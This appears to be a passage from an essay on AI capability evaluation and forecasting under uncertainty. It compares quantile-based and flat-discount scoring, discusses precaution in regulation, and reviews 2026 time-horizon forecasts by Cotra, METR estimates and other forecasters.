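Deducting more from a score when it is less certain gives AI developers a reason to test more. Suppose a model scores 78% however long the test is. One buyer considers overestimating the model nine times as bad as underestimating it, and so uses the 10% quantile of the model's estimated true score. A longer test reduces the uncertainty and moves that quantile closer to 78%. Another buyer takes four points off every score, so the model gets 74% however long the test is.

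| Questions in the test | Figure used by the buyer with the quantile rule | Figure used by the buyer with a flat discount |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 74.2% | 74% |
| 800 | 76.1% | 74% |
| 2,000 | 76.8% | 74% |

The developer can gain 2.6 points with the first buyer by writing 1,800 more questions, and nothing with the second.

The two sides in 1994 disagreed about whether caution encourages research. Finkel thought that much more money went into showing that risks were lower than into showing that they were higher, so an agency should start with high estimates and let research bring them down. The National Academies rebuttal warned that a demanding test for new evidence would discourage scientists from producing it. The rebuttal's main example suggests otherwise, though one case can't settle the matter. While the cautious default was in place, scientists measured how much formaldehyde reached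 the relevant tissue, and the upper estimate of cancer risk at one part per million fell from 1.6% to 0.28%, and then to 0.033%.

For dangerous capabilities, a cautious default puts the burden of proof on AI developers, who have the most money, the best access to the model and the strongest motive to correct an alarming score.

A developer can reduce a penalty for wide intervals by leaving out sources of error instead of measuring more precisely. An interval that reflects only reruns of the same tasks will be penalized less than one that includes other sources of error too. Whoever sets the penalty therefore has to specify which errors the interval must include.

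A regulator could also score evaluators afterwards, using the penalties in the quantile rule. Suppose an evaluator reports 81.8% as the 90% quantile, and a stronger team later gets 90% from the same model. At nine penalty points for each percentage point of underestimate, the evaluator's penalty is 74. If the stronger team gets 79% instead, the penalty is only 2.8, at one penalty point for each percentage point of overestimate. An evaluator who always reported 100% to be safe would be penalized 10 points in the first case and 21 in the second. Over many models, evaluators do best by reporting the quantile they believe, but the method works only if someone pays for the second test.

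Leaving caution to the decision-maker also creates bad incentives. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration worries too much about harm from drugs it approves and too little about harm from keeping good drugs off the market, partly because it wants to avoid blame. An AI regulator could have the same bias, and a company that wants to release a model could have the opposite one. Publishing the distribution at least lets outsiders check for these biases. If a regulator restricts a model with a 2% chance of being over the threshold, it must think that a missed danger is at least 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and outsiders can ask why.

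### What it costs to underestimate progress

Guarding against one kind of error always exposes someone to the opposite error. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that a strong rule of precaution gives no guidance, because inaction carries risks too. A low forecast of AI progress looks cautious to an investor, but it can leave a regulator unprepared.

Cotra's January forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but Cotra went higher because recent progress might be faster than that trend.

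A steady path from five hours to 24 would have passed 12 hours in late July. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, by METR's estimate, so a regulator who had used the median to schedule safeguards for 12-hour models would have been more than five months late. But the estimate was noisy. Correcting for errors in human times lowers it to 7 hours 38 minutes, which puts the model only about two months ahead of the path.

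Because Cotra published percentiles, readers who worried about different errors could have used the same forecast. If we extend it on a logarithmic scale, a regulator who considered underestimating capability nine times as bad as overestimating it would have planned for about 52 hours by December. A buyer with the opposite view would have planned for about 12. The regulator would then have expected 12-hour models in late May, which cuts the delay to less than four months. Caution would not have helped enough, because the forecast's spread was too narrow.

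In March, Cotra revised the year-end forecast to over 100 hours on tasks like those in METR's suite. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, and also relied on evidence from outside the suite. Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, very precisely specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

Other forecasters had also underestimated the pace of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that most people on a forecasting panel expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd's own forecasts were often halfway between the long-run trend and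 the faster trend since 2024. This built caution into the estimates, where readers could not see or remove it.

Leaning the other way doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *AI 2027* is a scenario of very fast progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote the scenario, later raised this figure to about 75%.

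Some revisions also reflect changes in the tests. Kokotajlo's estimate of the current doubling time for time horizons fell from 5.5 months to 4, partly because METR's revised suite showed a faster trend than the old one (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

The same problem affects any verdict on Cotra's forecasts. The March revision was for tasks like those in the old suite, but Newsroom America reports that the November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, on which models may have shorter horizons. The 27-hour horizons that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November therefore may not contradict the March revision, even though they seem to support the January median instead.

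Measurement error probably can't explain the whole difference. Suppose the 27 hours could be too low by a factor of two from sampling and a factor of 2.3 from errors in human times. Multiplying the two gives 124 hours, but that piles up margins. If the errors are independent, the combined factor is

$$e^{\sqrt{(\ln 2)^2+(\ln 2.3)^2}} \approx 3.0$$

which gives about 80 hours. On the new tasks, then, 100 hours was probably too high. On the old ones, nobody has a reliable measurement, because the best models have outgrown them.

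A buyer could have followed all these forecasts and still been disappointed by the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Adjusting those models' scores would have misled this buyer if they were raised because forecasters had been too slow, or a regulator if they were lowered because of the results at Epoch.
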